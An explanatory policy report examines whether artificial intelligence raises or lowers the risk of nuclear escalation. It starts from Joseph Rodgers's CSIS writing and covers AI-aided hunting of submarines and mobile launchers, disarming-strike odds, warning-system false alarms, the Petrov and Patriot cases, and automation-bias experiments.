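# Joseph Rodgers on whether AI raises or dampens nuclear escalation risk

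## What Joseph Rodgers has published on nuclear escalation and AI

Joseph Rodgers is a nuclear policy analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, where he is deputy director of the Project on Nuclear Issues. Nuclear escalation is the process by which a dispute or war between states moves toward the use of nuclear weapons. The effect of artificial intelligence on that process is disputed. Software that sorts sensor data quickly might give leaders a clearer picture and more time to think, or it might help an attacker find hidden missiles, pass on false alarms and rush decisions. Rodgers has written a lot about escalation but very little about AI. His most direct statement on AI is a sentence about propaganda rather than weapons, at the end of a January 2024 essay.

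CSIS lists his research subjects as the nuclear nonproliferation regime, US nuclear modernization and open-source intelligence, which is analysis of public material such as commercial satellite photographs. He has a master's degree in nonproliferation and terrorism from the Middlebury Institute for International Studies and is a doctoral student in biodefense at George Mason University. His work in 2026 has dealt mostly with Iran and China. In August, Williams, Rodgers and Adamopoulos published *Risks of Racing*, a study of arms racing whose summary does not mention AI. They used historical sources and expert workshops to judge how Russia and China would respond to four American and British nuclear buildups. They concluded that neither country is likely to abandon its own expansion, though both may see some Western weapons as more escalatory than others. In September, Rodgers, Douglas Comstock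 and Joseph Bermudez published satellite imagery of growing construction at Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected underground nuclear site in Iran.

### Disinformation and the 2024 essay

Rodgers's essay, *Information Pollution and What It Means for Arms Control*, is about Russian campaigns to discredit arms control agreements. "Artificial general intelligence (AGI) such as ChatGPT", he writes in the last paragraph, will make it easy to draft hundreds of fictitious narratives for such campaigns. He adds that deep fakes of political leaders (fabricated but realistic video or audio) could already make political crises worse. AGI usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, which the ChatGPT of January 2024 did not, but his prediction doesn't depend on that label.

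The essay's argument does depend on how disinformation works, and Rodgers gives three cases. After Syrian forces dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing between 40 and 70 people, Russian and Syrian officials and state media spread many contradictory stories. Networks of what Rodgers calls synthetic actors, including bots and paid trolls, amplified these stories. He reports that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies found some of these networks hinting at nuclear escalation if Western states retaliated. This is the closest the essay comes to discussing nuclear use. The other two cases are the false claim that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, and Russia's denials that it had broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

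Rodgers's cases give mixed evidence on whether mass-produced machine-written text would have made these campaigns more effective. He finds that Russia floats dozens of narratives, waits to see which one catches on, and then promotes it more heavily, which suggests that a program that drafts stories by the hundred would help. But the first falsehoods about Douma had little effect while mainstream outlets were covering the attack. They took hold after those outlets had moved on, and spread further once an actress, a professor at MIT and a presidential candidate repeated parts of them. In the INF dispute, Russian diplomats used no advanced techniques. They benefited from American secrecy, since Washington published no concrete explanation of the violation until November 2018. Trusted messengers and slow rebuttals seem to have mattered more than the volume of text. Rodgers also warns that a falsehood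 can go viral without changing any policy.

The sentence on ChatGPT is a reasonable but untested forecast, and it covers only arms control. Rodgers argues that polluted information makes it harder to prove whether a state is keeping a treaty, but he does not consider how a deep fake would affect a leader deciding whether to launch. His remedies are general: preemptive action against disinformation campaigns, faster declassification of intelligence, a channel in future treaties for complaints about disinformation, and support for open-source investigators.

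Rodgers wrote about those investigators in an earlier piece, a response to the political scientist Amy Zegart in Williams and colleagues' *Next Generation Reactions* (2023). He mentions AI once, listing machine learning among the methods that analysts outside government use to study weapons programs, and does not discuss synthetic images or text. He worries about human errors, such as a claim that Saddam Hussein had carried out a secret nuclear test in 1989, or a 2011 estimate by Phillip Karber and a group of Georgetown students that Chinese tunnels held up to 3,000 hidden warheads. Other analysts went back to the images behind the Karber estimate and found serious mistakes, which Rodgers takes as evidence that the community can correct itself. Heather Williams, who directs the project, wrote in her introduction that open-source intelligence is increasingly vulnerable to "poisoning". Her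 word suggests deliberate sabotage more strongly than Rodgers's text does.

### The vocabulary of nuclear stability

Rodgers explains escalation in terms that nuclear analysts have used for decades. A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, chiefly those on submarines and mobile missiles. A *counterforce strike* is an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons and their command system. *Strategic stability* is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. It exists when each has a second-strike force that the other cannot destroy, because neither would gain much by attacking first. Its opposite in a confrontation is *crisis instability*, in which each side sees an advantage in striking first. Lachlan MacKenzie argues in the 2023 collection that leaders will act on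 their own perception of whether a counterforce strike could succeed, even if it is mistaken.

A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing in retaliation after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands. This saves the missiles from destruction, but if the warning is false, the state will have fired first. *Decision time* is the number of minutes a leader has between a credible warning and the last moment to act.

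Leaders receive warnings and give orders through *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), a system of sensors, networks and procedures. Its designers must keep the weapons always ready, even under an attack meant to kill the leadership, while ensuring that they never fire without authorization. Melissa Chan describes this dilemma in the same collection, drawing on the scholars Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes AI as a special risk to the integrity of NC3.

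*Situational awareness* is knowledge of what an adversary's forces are doing, drawn from sensors and intelligence. For *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues spent two years studying whether new sensing technologies lower or raise the risk of escalation in a crisis, and asked whether there can be "too much of a good thing". *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It is a hazard wherever people rely on software to interpret sensor data before making a decision.

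### Three paths to nuclear use

Rodgers's chapter "Perceptions and Paths for Nuclear Use" describes three *paths to nuclear use*: surprise attack, unintentional or unauthorized use, and the escalation of a conventional war. The chapter appears in Adamopoulos and colleagues' *Strategic Trends 2025*, a CSIS volume published in November 2025. Rodgers presents the paths partly as history, because fear of each one led to its own safeguards.

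In the early Cold War, American planners' main fear was a "bolt from the blue", a Soviet first strike without warning that would disable US nuclear forces before they could respond. The memory of Pearl Harbor and political talk of a "missile gap" around 1960 fed the fear. To make sure enough weapons would survive, Washington spread them across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, hardened the missile silos, and kept submarines on constant patrol and some bombers in the air. In the 1970s new systems for detecting and tracking missile launches made launch on warning possible. Bombers later waited beside the runway instead of in the air, but the aim was still to make an attacker expect unacceptable damage in return. The arrangement assumes that the attacker cannot find the submarines, and much of the argument about AI and surprise attack concerns that assumption.

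Rodgers begins his discussion of accidents and unauthorized use by noting at least 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons since 1950. In the best known, at Damascus, Arkansas, a Titan II missile exploded after a repair worker dropped a tool that struck its fuel tank. Engineers responded with the "one-point safety" standard, which requires that detonating one of a warhead's conventional explosives not produce a nuclear yield. Washington and Moscow agreed to keep their long-range missiles aimed at open ocean so that a stray launch would not start a war. In the 1960s American engineers invented the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents a weapon from arming without the right code. The locks let commanders disperse weapons, which helps the weapons survive, while political leaders keep the final say. Rodgers also cites the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, at which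 governments pledged to guard nuclear material against terrorists.

These measures guard against a bomb that goes off by mistake and a crew that acts without orders. They do little to stop a president with full authority and the correct codes from ordering a launch because a warning system was wrong. Rodgers puts technical malfunction and human error on this path but does not discuss false alarms, even where he mentions launch on warning. Automation bias could contribute to a mistaken launch if officers accepted a machine's false alarm as real.

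Most of the chapter covers the remaining path, a conventional war in which one side uses nuclear weapons to win or to avoid defeat. Rodgers calls this the predominant narrative today. He cites Russia's war in Ukraine, the repeated nuclear threats by President Putin and senior Russian officers, and the debate over whether Moscow would "escalate to de-escalate" by using a small nuclear weapon to shock its opponents into ending a war on Russian terms. He acknowledges that scholars disagree about the threshold for such a strike, but he thinks Russia plainly has the means. He also points to China's expanding arsenal and its possible move toward launch on warning. All this is evidence of what policymakers fear. Rodgers does not estimate in the chapter how likely each path is, and a path may remain just as dangerous when planners pay less attention to it.

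Rodgers argues that the United States should strengthen its theater forces, the nuclear weapons meant for a regional war. Russia has an estimated 1,477 nonstrategic weapons, roughly ten times as many as the United States has in NATO, and he supports a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines and ships, along with more aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs. He also wants the United States to reassure its allies, whose doubts about Washington led Britain and France to announce closer nuclear coordination in July 2025. Finally, he calls for diplomacy, beginning with a joint statement by the leaders of the five recognized nuclear powers that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Rodgers wants all of these at once, but he calls ending or preventing the conventional war "the only surefire way" to close this path, which has no technical safeguard equivalent to a coded lock.

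Rodgers does not mention AI in the chapter, so anyone who applies the three paths to AI is extending the scheme beyond what he wrote. The chapter also does not quite match its description in the volume's introduction, where Adamopoulos, Doreen Horschig and Reja Younis write that Rodgers shows how integrating nuclear and conventional systems may create new and erratic routes to escalation. He hardly touches that subject. He discusses aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional bombs, but as a deterrent worth buying, and does not ask whether an enemy might mistake a conventional sortie for a nuclear one.

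### What colleagues wrote about automation and drones

Rodgers's colleagues have gone further. In January 2025, his project held a live debate on AI in NC3, which Williams opened. In December 2025, it published a CSIS collection of papers by younger scholars, including a chapter on AI in nuclear arms control. Rodgers contributed proofreading and feedback. The project's own text for the volume, reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2025), lists AI with hypersonic weapons, autonomous systems and cyber capabilities as innovations that "compress decision times" and raise the risk of miscalculation. In its summary of *Strategic Trends 2025*, CSIS makes a similar but more cautious claim, that emerging technologies "may" blur the line between nuclear and conventional conflict.

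The plainest warning about AI in *Strategic Trends 2025* is in the foreword by Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council. Vaddi grants that AI and automation can make conventional forces much better at deterring an attack, but sees a danger when machines act without a human in the decision loop while an enemy's strategic weapons are at risk. Automated drones, cyber weapons and long-range missiles might threaten a country's nuclear force so badly that it felt pressure to use the force before losing it. In Rodgers's scheme, which Vaddi does not use, this would be a conventional war causing crisis instability. Bailey Schiff's chapter covers a possible restraint, the emerging norm that humans, not machines, should control nuclear decisions. Efforts to formalize the norm among the five recognized nuclear powers have stalled, and Schiff leaves open whether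 Russia will settle its public position on automation.

Younis's chapter is about drones and, unlike Vaddi's foreword, can draw on recent cases. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, both sides flew drones capable of surveillance or attack. Younis argues that a defender could have mistaken a surveillance flight for the start of a strike on a command center or missile site, and would have had little time to check. Drones also spread confusion because rumors about who launched what travel faster than anyone can verify them. Williams, summarizing the chapter in the volume's conclusion, writes that new technology and misperception "could shorten decision timelines". Younis also cites Erik Lin-Greenberg, a scholar who disagrees. He argues that drones make conflict less escalatory because they improve intelligence and because attacking one gives less offense than attacking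 a crewed aircraft. Younis replies that Lin-Greenberg overlooks how ambiguous drones are and how easily they can reach nuclear infrastructure.

The record so far partly supports Lin-Greenberg. India and Pakistan stopped short of full-scale war. In June 2025, Ukraine reportedly sent 117 small drones against Russian air bases in Operation Spider's Web and damaged or destroyed a significant number of the bombers in Russia's nuclear force. Russia responded with large drone attacks on Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons. Younis sees both outcomes as a warning, since governments may mistake luck or restraint for control. That may be right, but two crises that ended without nuclear use cannot show it. The cases also only partly apply to AI, because a person can fly a small drone by remote control without it.

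Younis's explanation for Russian restraint is more directly relevant to AI. Losing bombers did not force Moscow to use its nuclear weapons or lose them, because its submarines and land-based missiles could still retaliate. By the same reasoning, a technology that could find and destroy those forces too would be far more dangerous than the drones of 2025.

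## Surprise attack: arguments about whether AI could expose second-strike forces

A surprise nuclear attack makes military sense only if it leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Analysts call such an attack a disarming strike, or a "splendid first strike". No state has ever attempted one, so anyone who argues that AI could revive the "bolt from the blue" Rodgers describes has to rely on engineering estimates and deduction.

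### How AI could help an attacker

In a 2025 interview on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, former White House technology director Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to defeat a second-strike force. An attacker could find and destroy all the weapons, disable NC3 so that no order to retaliate gets through, or build missile defenses that stop whatever survives.

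Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are very quiet and the ocean is noisy. AI might help by combining weak clues from sonar recordings, magnetic readings (a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field) and satellite radar images, which may show a faint wake on the surface. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report submarines as they pass. He cites Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research program that sought to train software to track targets at sea better than people do.

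Finding mobile missiles is closer to what AI already does well. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives programmers plenty of pictures for training the software. In most unclassified models, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so the software would not have to find its exact position. Because warheads are limited, an algorithm that shrinks the area lets the attacker cover more launchers.

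Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, and the hardest to assess. Hacking might only delay retaliation while other weapons carried out the destruction. American NC3 has more than 150 separate systems, and some states' command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not reach them. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate if they conclude that the country has been destroyed. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the difficulty of gaining covert control over NC3 "cannot be overstated", but warns that attempts could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

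In missile defense, software has a narrower task. It must predict the paths of possibly hundreds of missiles and pick out the real warheads among decoys in under 30 minutes. But the training data would come largely from the adversary's missile tests, which an adversary who expects to be watched can disguise.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attack destroys each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. These numbers are invented for illustration. On average 5 launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the probability rises to 0.99, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none does is about 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need to destroy each one with probability of about 0.9995.

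*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mostly about the race to build AGI, gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile for a leader facing these odds. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds completely, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With I set to zero, a 0.6% chance of success means that success must be worth about 168 times the damage from retaliation. At 37%, it must be worth 1.7 times the damage, which is still a lot if retaliation destroys several cities.

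The assumption of independence matters more than any of these numbers. An attacker would use the same satellites, algorithm and war plan against every launcher, so the attempts would tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, a sensor breakthrough has a 95% chance of exposing all 100 launchers and a 5% chance of exposing none. Each launcher still faces a 95% chance of destruction, and 5 survive on average. But the chance that none survives is 95% instead of 0.6%, and the prize need only be worth about a nineteenth of the damage.

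A shared countermeasure has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher. If there is a 10% chance that the defender has decoys the attacker does not know about, and these cut the probability to 0.5 for every launcher at once, the chance of a perfect strike falls only from 37% to 33%. But in one case out of ten, about 50 launchers survive. A planner who treated the launchers as independent would see almost no risk of that.

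An attacker would therefore need to know that the whole system worked, and could not test it against real targets without risking war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know "with 100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons were. In *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), Jacob Stokes and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argue that the risk from any use of AI near nuclear weapons depends on the role left to humans, how far the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favors offense or defense.

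### The dispute over an AI capabilities gap

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that AI favors the attacker. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that disarming strikes have always been too expensive rather than impossible. His argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out a weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as its rival to keep up. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the intellectual work in aerospace by the mid-2030s and to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites that watch the oceans and roads, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens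 of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while a rival without such AI would still pay the old prices for every new silo or submarine.

His figures support a smaller saving. They come from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI eliminated both expenses, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the remaining costs, which include materials and technicians' labor, to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that cheaper engineering would lower component prices, which might close some of the gap. But in his example of a successful defense, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredth of its original price, and a tenfold cut would only bring its cost down to that of the missile.

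Pimpale's argument also depends on the defender being slow, which has some support. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up research, an adversary might find ways to defeat such systems faster than their owners can modify them. But attackers have to build things too, and O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone for the US Navy, is about five years late.

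Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even cheap hardware would be enough. Their main objection at sea is that physics limits underwater drones. Most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and searching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. A more recent assessment, Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026), also concluded that the laws of physics, for now, keep the seas "far from transparent" despite the AI revolution. Pimpale partly agrees. He writes that satellites could reveal a submarine only temporarily, since radar detects wakes in certain conditions and laser sensors need clear weather. Only underwater drones, he writes, could follow one continuously. He expects AI research to make the drones more autonomous. That would reduce their need to communicate, but a drone that finds a submarine would still have to report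 it in time for a strike.

The delay between detection and impact also helps mobile launchers survive. Horowitz points out that an attacker who locates one must send its position to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive, while the launcher keeps moving. A launcher driving at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometers of its last known position after five minutes, and within 30 kilometers after half an hour. The second area is 36 times as large, although a launcher that has to stay on roads can reach only part of either area.

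Defenders can also make the search harder at little cost by hanging netting over roads, building decoy launchers, jamming signals, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated radar satellites tracking mobile launchers. He found that a working system would need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat it. If Pimpale is right about costs, the satellites might become affordable, but the countermeasures would still be cheap. Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that simple countermeasures would cast doubt on persistent radar tracking of China's DF-31 missiles, but that the missiles' survival was "not guaranteed" because the American arsenal was so large.

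AI could also help countries hide their nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that the race for superintelligence could create temporary opportunities for a disarming strike. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects AI to improve military deception and calls AI a potential "fog of war machine".

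The reply also depends on how much success an attacker needs, which experts dispute. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so Winter-Levy argues that if even one escaped, it would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, summarizes the pair's view as being that even a 95% effective strike would not change the geopolitical stakes. Winter-Levy says most academic specialists agree. American policy has long followed a different view, called damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, a strike that destroys 95 of 100 launchers has real value, and the formula above is misleading because it assigns the same damage D to every failure, whether one launcher survives or all of them do. Better sensors cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what losses a government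 would accept.

Winter-Levy concedes that second-strike forces could be exposed for periods if AI advances faster than threatened states can adapt. Something similar happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realize, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The Navy never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, and the United States did not attack, but one such episode is weak evidence about a future attacker with far better tools. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, grants that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible but doubts that any attacker could be certain enough to launch one.

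Neither side can put a probability on a successful strike. States keep their ability to track submarines secret, and they may also be hiding the most important countermeasures. Nobody can measure in advance how strongly the failures would be linked, which would decide the result. The physical objections are better supported than Pimpale's forecast of costs, and they make a disarming strike on a major nuclear power look very unlikely with current sensors, but they cannot rule out a detection method that no one has thought of yet.

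### How fear alone could cause instability

Governments may react long before anyone settles the technical question. Pimpale warns that if major powers merely believe AI could make their deterrents less effective, they will have reason to expand their arsenals, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes a similar process, in which states that fear losing their weapons move toward hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

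Extending the formula shows how this becomes crisis instability. The formula so far assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose instead that a leader thinks the rival may strike first and that this would do as much damage as retaliation would. If a first strike has a 37% chance of success, the leader does better by striking once the chance of being attacked seems higher than 63%, even with nothing to gain from the war. If a first strike has a 0.6% chance of success, the threshold rises above 99%. These thresholds are as artificial as the numbers used to calculate them, but they show why secure forces make a crisis more stable and why a false belief that forces are vulnerable could be as dangerous as a true one.

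AI may make such beliefs hard to correct. Winter-Levy notes that rivals could see a country fill the ocean with sensors, but might not notice if its software suddenly became much better at interpreting data it already had. A country that had made no such breakthrough would also struggle to prove this to a nervous rival.

The CSIS study *Under the Nuclear Shadow* explains why better information does not reliably help. *Key Takeaways from Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, lists the benefits and risks of each sensing technology. Satellite radar can follow military movements through cloud, which could reassure a government that its rival's missiles have not left their bases. The same images help it target those missiles if they do leave. The paper therefore labels such radar "preemptive", meaning that it lets a state act against an adversary's plans before the adversary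 can carry them out. It labels some submarine-detection methods "action-enabling" because they create new military options. It credits AI analysis tools with speed and precision but marks them as vulnerable to interference.

Hersman and colleagues attribute the danger to what they call provocation and entanglement. In provocation, a state sees a rival collecting information and believes the rival is preparing to attack. In entanglement, sensors meant for conventional war also detect nuclear forces. Leaders may then conclude that their own weapons are exposed, or that they have a chance to disarm the other side.

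The study's evidence comes from eight tabletop exercises in 2019, in which about 150 scholars, officials and other experts discussed imaginary crises with China and North Korea. Participants often thought the risk of provoking the adversary outweighed the value of the extra information from sensors. This caution could prevent an attack, but the authors point out that a government that doesn't use its sensors may be surprised by a real threat. The exercises took place at American institutions, so they are a poor guide to how Beijing or Pyongyang would react to the same sensors.

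### Horowitz on confidence in second-strike forces

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on stability depends on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. A government that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war may be willing to risk using unreliable software in exchange for speed or endurance, while one that trusts its submarines to survive has little reason to do so. He suggests this helps explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and why North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting.

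Attackers can also be overconfident. Horowitz expects militaries to overestimate a new technology at first, distrust it after failures, and only later judge it accurately. In the early period, leaders might wrongly think AI surveillance gives them an advantage and take more risks in a crisis. They might then attempt a disarming strike even though physical obstacles would protect the victim's missiles.

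Horowitz calls his argument a prediction and says there is not yet empirical evidence to decide between the optimists and the pessimists. Russia shows how hard the argument would be to test. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Horowitz links its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its sense of conventional inferiority to the United States. But a state can feel that inferiority and still trust its missiles to survive an attack. AI may also change the confidence in survival that is supposed to explain how states use AI, since better surveillance by one side gives the other new reason to doubt that its forces would survive.

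The countermeasures states adopt out of that doubt make a disarming strike harder but an accident more likely. Winter-Levy lists driving launchers faster, communicating less to avoid interception, and giving commanders authority to fire without orders from the capital.

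## Accidental use: evidence from warning systems and human reliance on machines

The coded locks that Rodgers describes don't protect against a launch that a president orders because of a false warning. AI might prevent such a mistake by interpreting sensor data faster and more accurately, or it might cause one by giving leaders confidence in a wrong answer. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake, so the evidence comes from near misses, accidents in conventional air defense, and experiments on how people treat advice from machines.

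### From detection to decision

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, said at the January 2025 CSIS debate that this leaves 25 to 30 minutes to respond, "with very little flex". Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight. Software and officers assess how many missiles there are, where they are heading and whether the warning is credible. Senior commanders then brief the president, who decides whether to retaliate. Any order to launch must reach the crews in time for their missiles to leave the ground before the incoming warheads land.

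Under launch on warning, these steps may leave "mere minutes" to decide, according to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. John Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing surveillance images with AI.

Mineiro argues that AI could give back some of those minutes by classifying a launch and calculating flight paths sooner. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, agrees that this could give leaders more time to de-escalate. But the saving cannot exceed the time that analysis takes now. In an invented example, a missile flies for 30 minutes, detection and assessment take 5, and briefing the president and carrying out the order take 15, which leaves the president 10 minutes to decide. Software that halves the time for detection and assessment adds 2.5 minutes. If an adversary's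 weapon arrives 10 minutes sooner, perhaps because it was launched from a submarine near the coast, the president has only 2.5 minutes to decide, even with the software.

Leaders might not use the extra time to think. At a February 2026 roundtable, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panelist argued that slowness can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. A military that prizes speed may respond sooner instead. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that commanders under pressure will choose from options generated by an algorithm and overlook better ones.

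### Petrov and the Patriot batteries

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. An alarm reported one American missile, then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, radar had not confirmed the launches, and he knew the satellite system was new.

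Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his role. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and several higher command centers would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time appear to have called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The case shows that a warning computer can be wrong and that an officer with wider knowledge can notice, but not how often other officers would do the same. The software was also far simpler than modern AI.

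Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, asked what an AI would have done in Petrov's place and answered, "Whatever it was trained to do." That is a fair worry, although a programmer could have included a rule that a first strike with only five missiles is unlikely. Software would have had more trouble catching the American false alarm of November 1979, when someone accidentally loaded a training tape into a working warning computer. Someone had to look beyond the computer's data to spot the error. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the data a real attack would produce.

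During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot air-defense batteries did not catch their system's errors and shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on March 23 and later a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained the operators "to trust the system's software".

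Misplaced trust was only part of the problem. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in exercises, and weak communications cut some batteries off from other radars that might have corrected them. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, calls the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures". The procedure was automatic because a heavy missile attack would leave little time for discussion. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success.

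People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Petrov's skepticism was valuable because he had good reasons for it, and a rule that officers should always distrust the computer would also cause deaths.

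### Why an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms

Patriot batteries shot down only two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one per 20,000. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft and nine enemy missiles. There were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate produced a large share of mistaken shots.

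Because real nuclear attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given period, d the chance that the system detects it, and f the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. The probability that an alarm is real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). For illustration, suppose p is 1 in 10,000, d is 99%, and f is 1 in 1,000. Over 10 million periods, the system would detect 990 real attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 9% of alarms would be real.

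If better AI cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and still 990 real ones, so about half of all alarms would be real. That would be a great improvement, but operators might also trust the alarms more. If they wrongly accepted 5% of the old system's false alarms, they would accept about 500. If the new system's better record led them to accept half of its false alarms, they would again accept about 500, and the tenfold drop in false alarms would not have reduced their mistakes.

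Adding a second sensor can make warnings more reliable than improving the first would. If radar is as accurate as the original satellite system and fails independently of it, an attack that both report is real about 99% of the time. But if one AI model interprets both sets of data, a single flaw could produce both alarms, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack. The 1979 training tape incident shows that a single fault can cause multiple false alarms even without AI.

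If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system is real about 91% of the time, so leaders would have good reason to take it seriously. But if unusual military activity also raises the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10, the figure falls back to 9%. The officers on duty might not know the rate had changed, since they would have measured it in peacetime.

### Experiments on automation bias

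Experiments can partly answer whether people would trust better machines too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to answer each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

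Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

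These figures measure reliance on AI, which is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. A thoroughly tested human analyst also persuaded people more often than a thoroughly tested algorithm did. The experiment therefore only modestly supports the idea that people defer to machines in particular.

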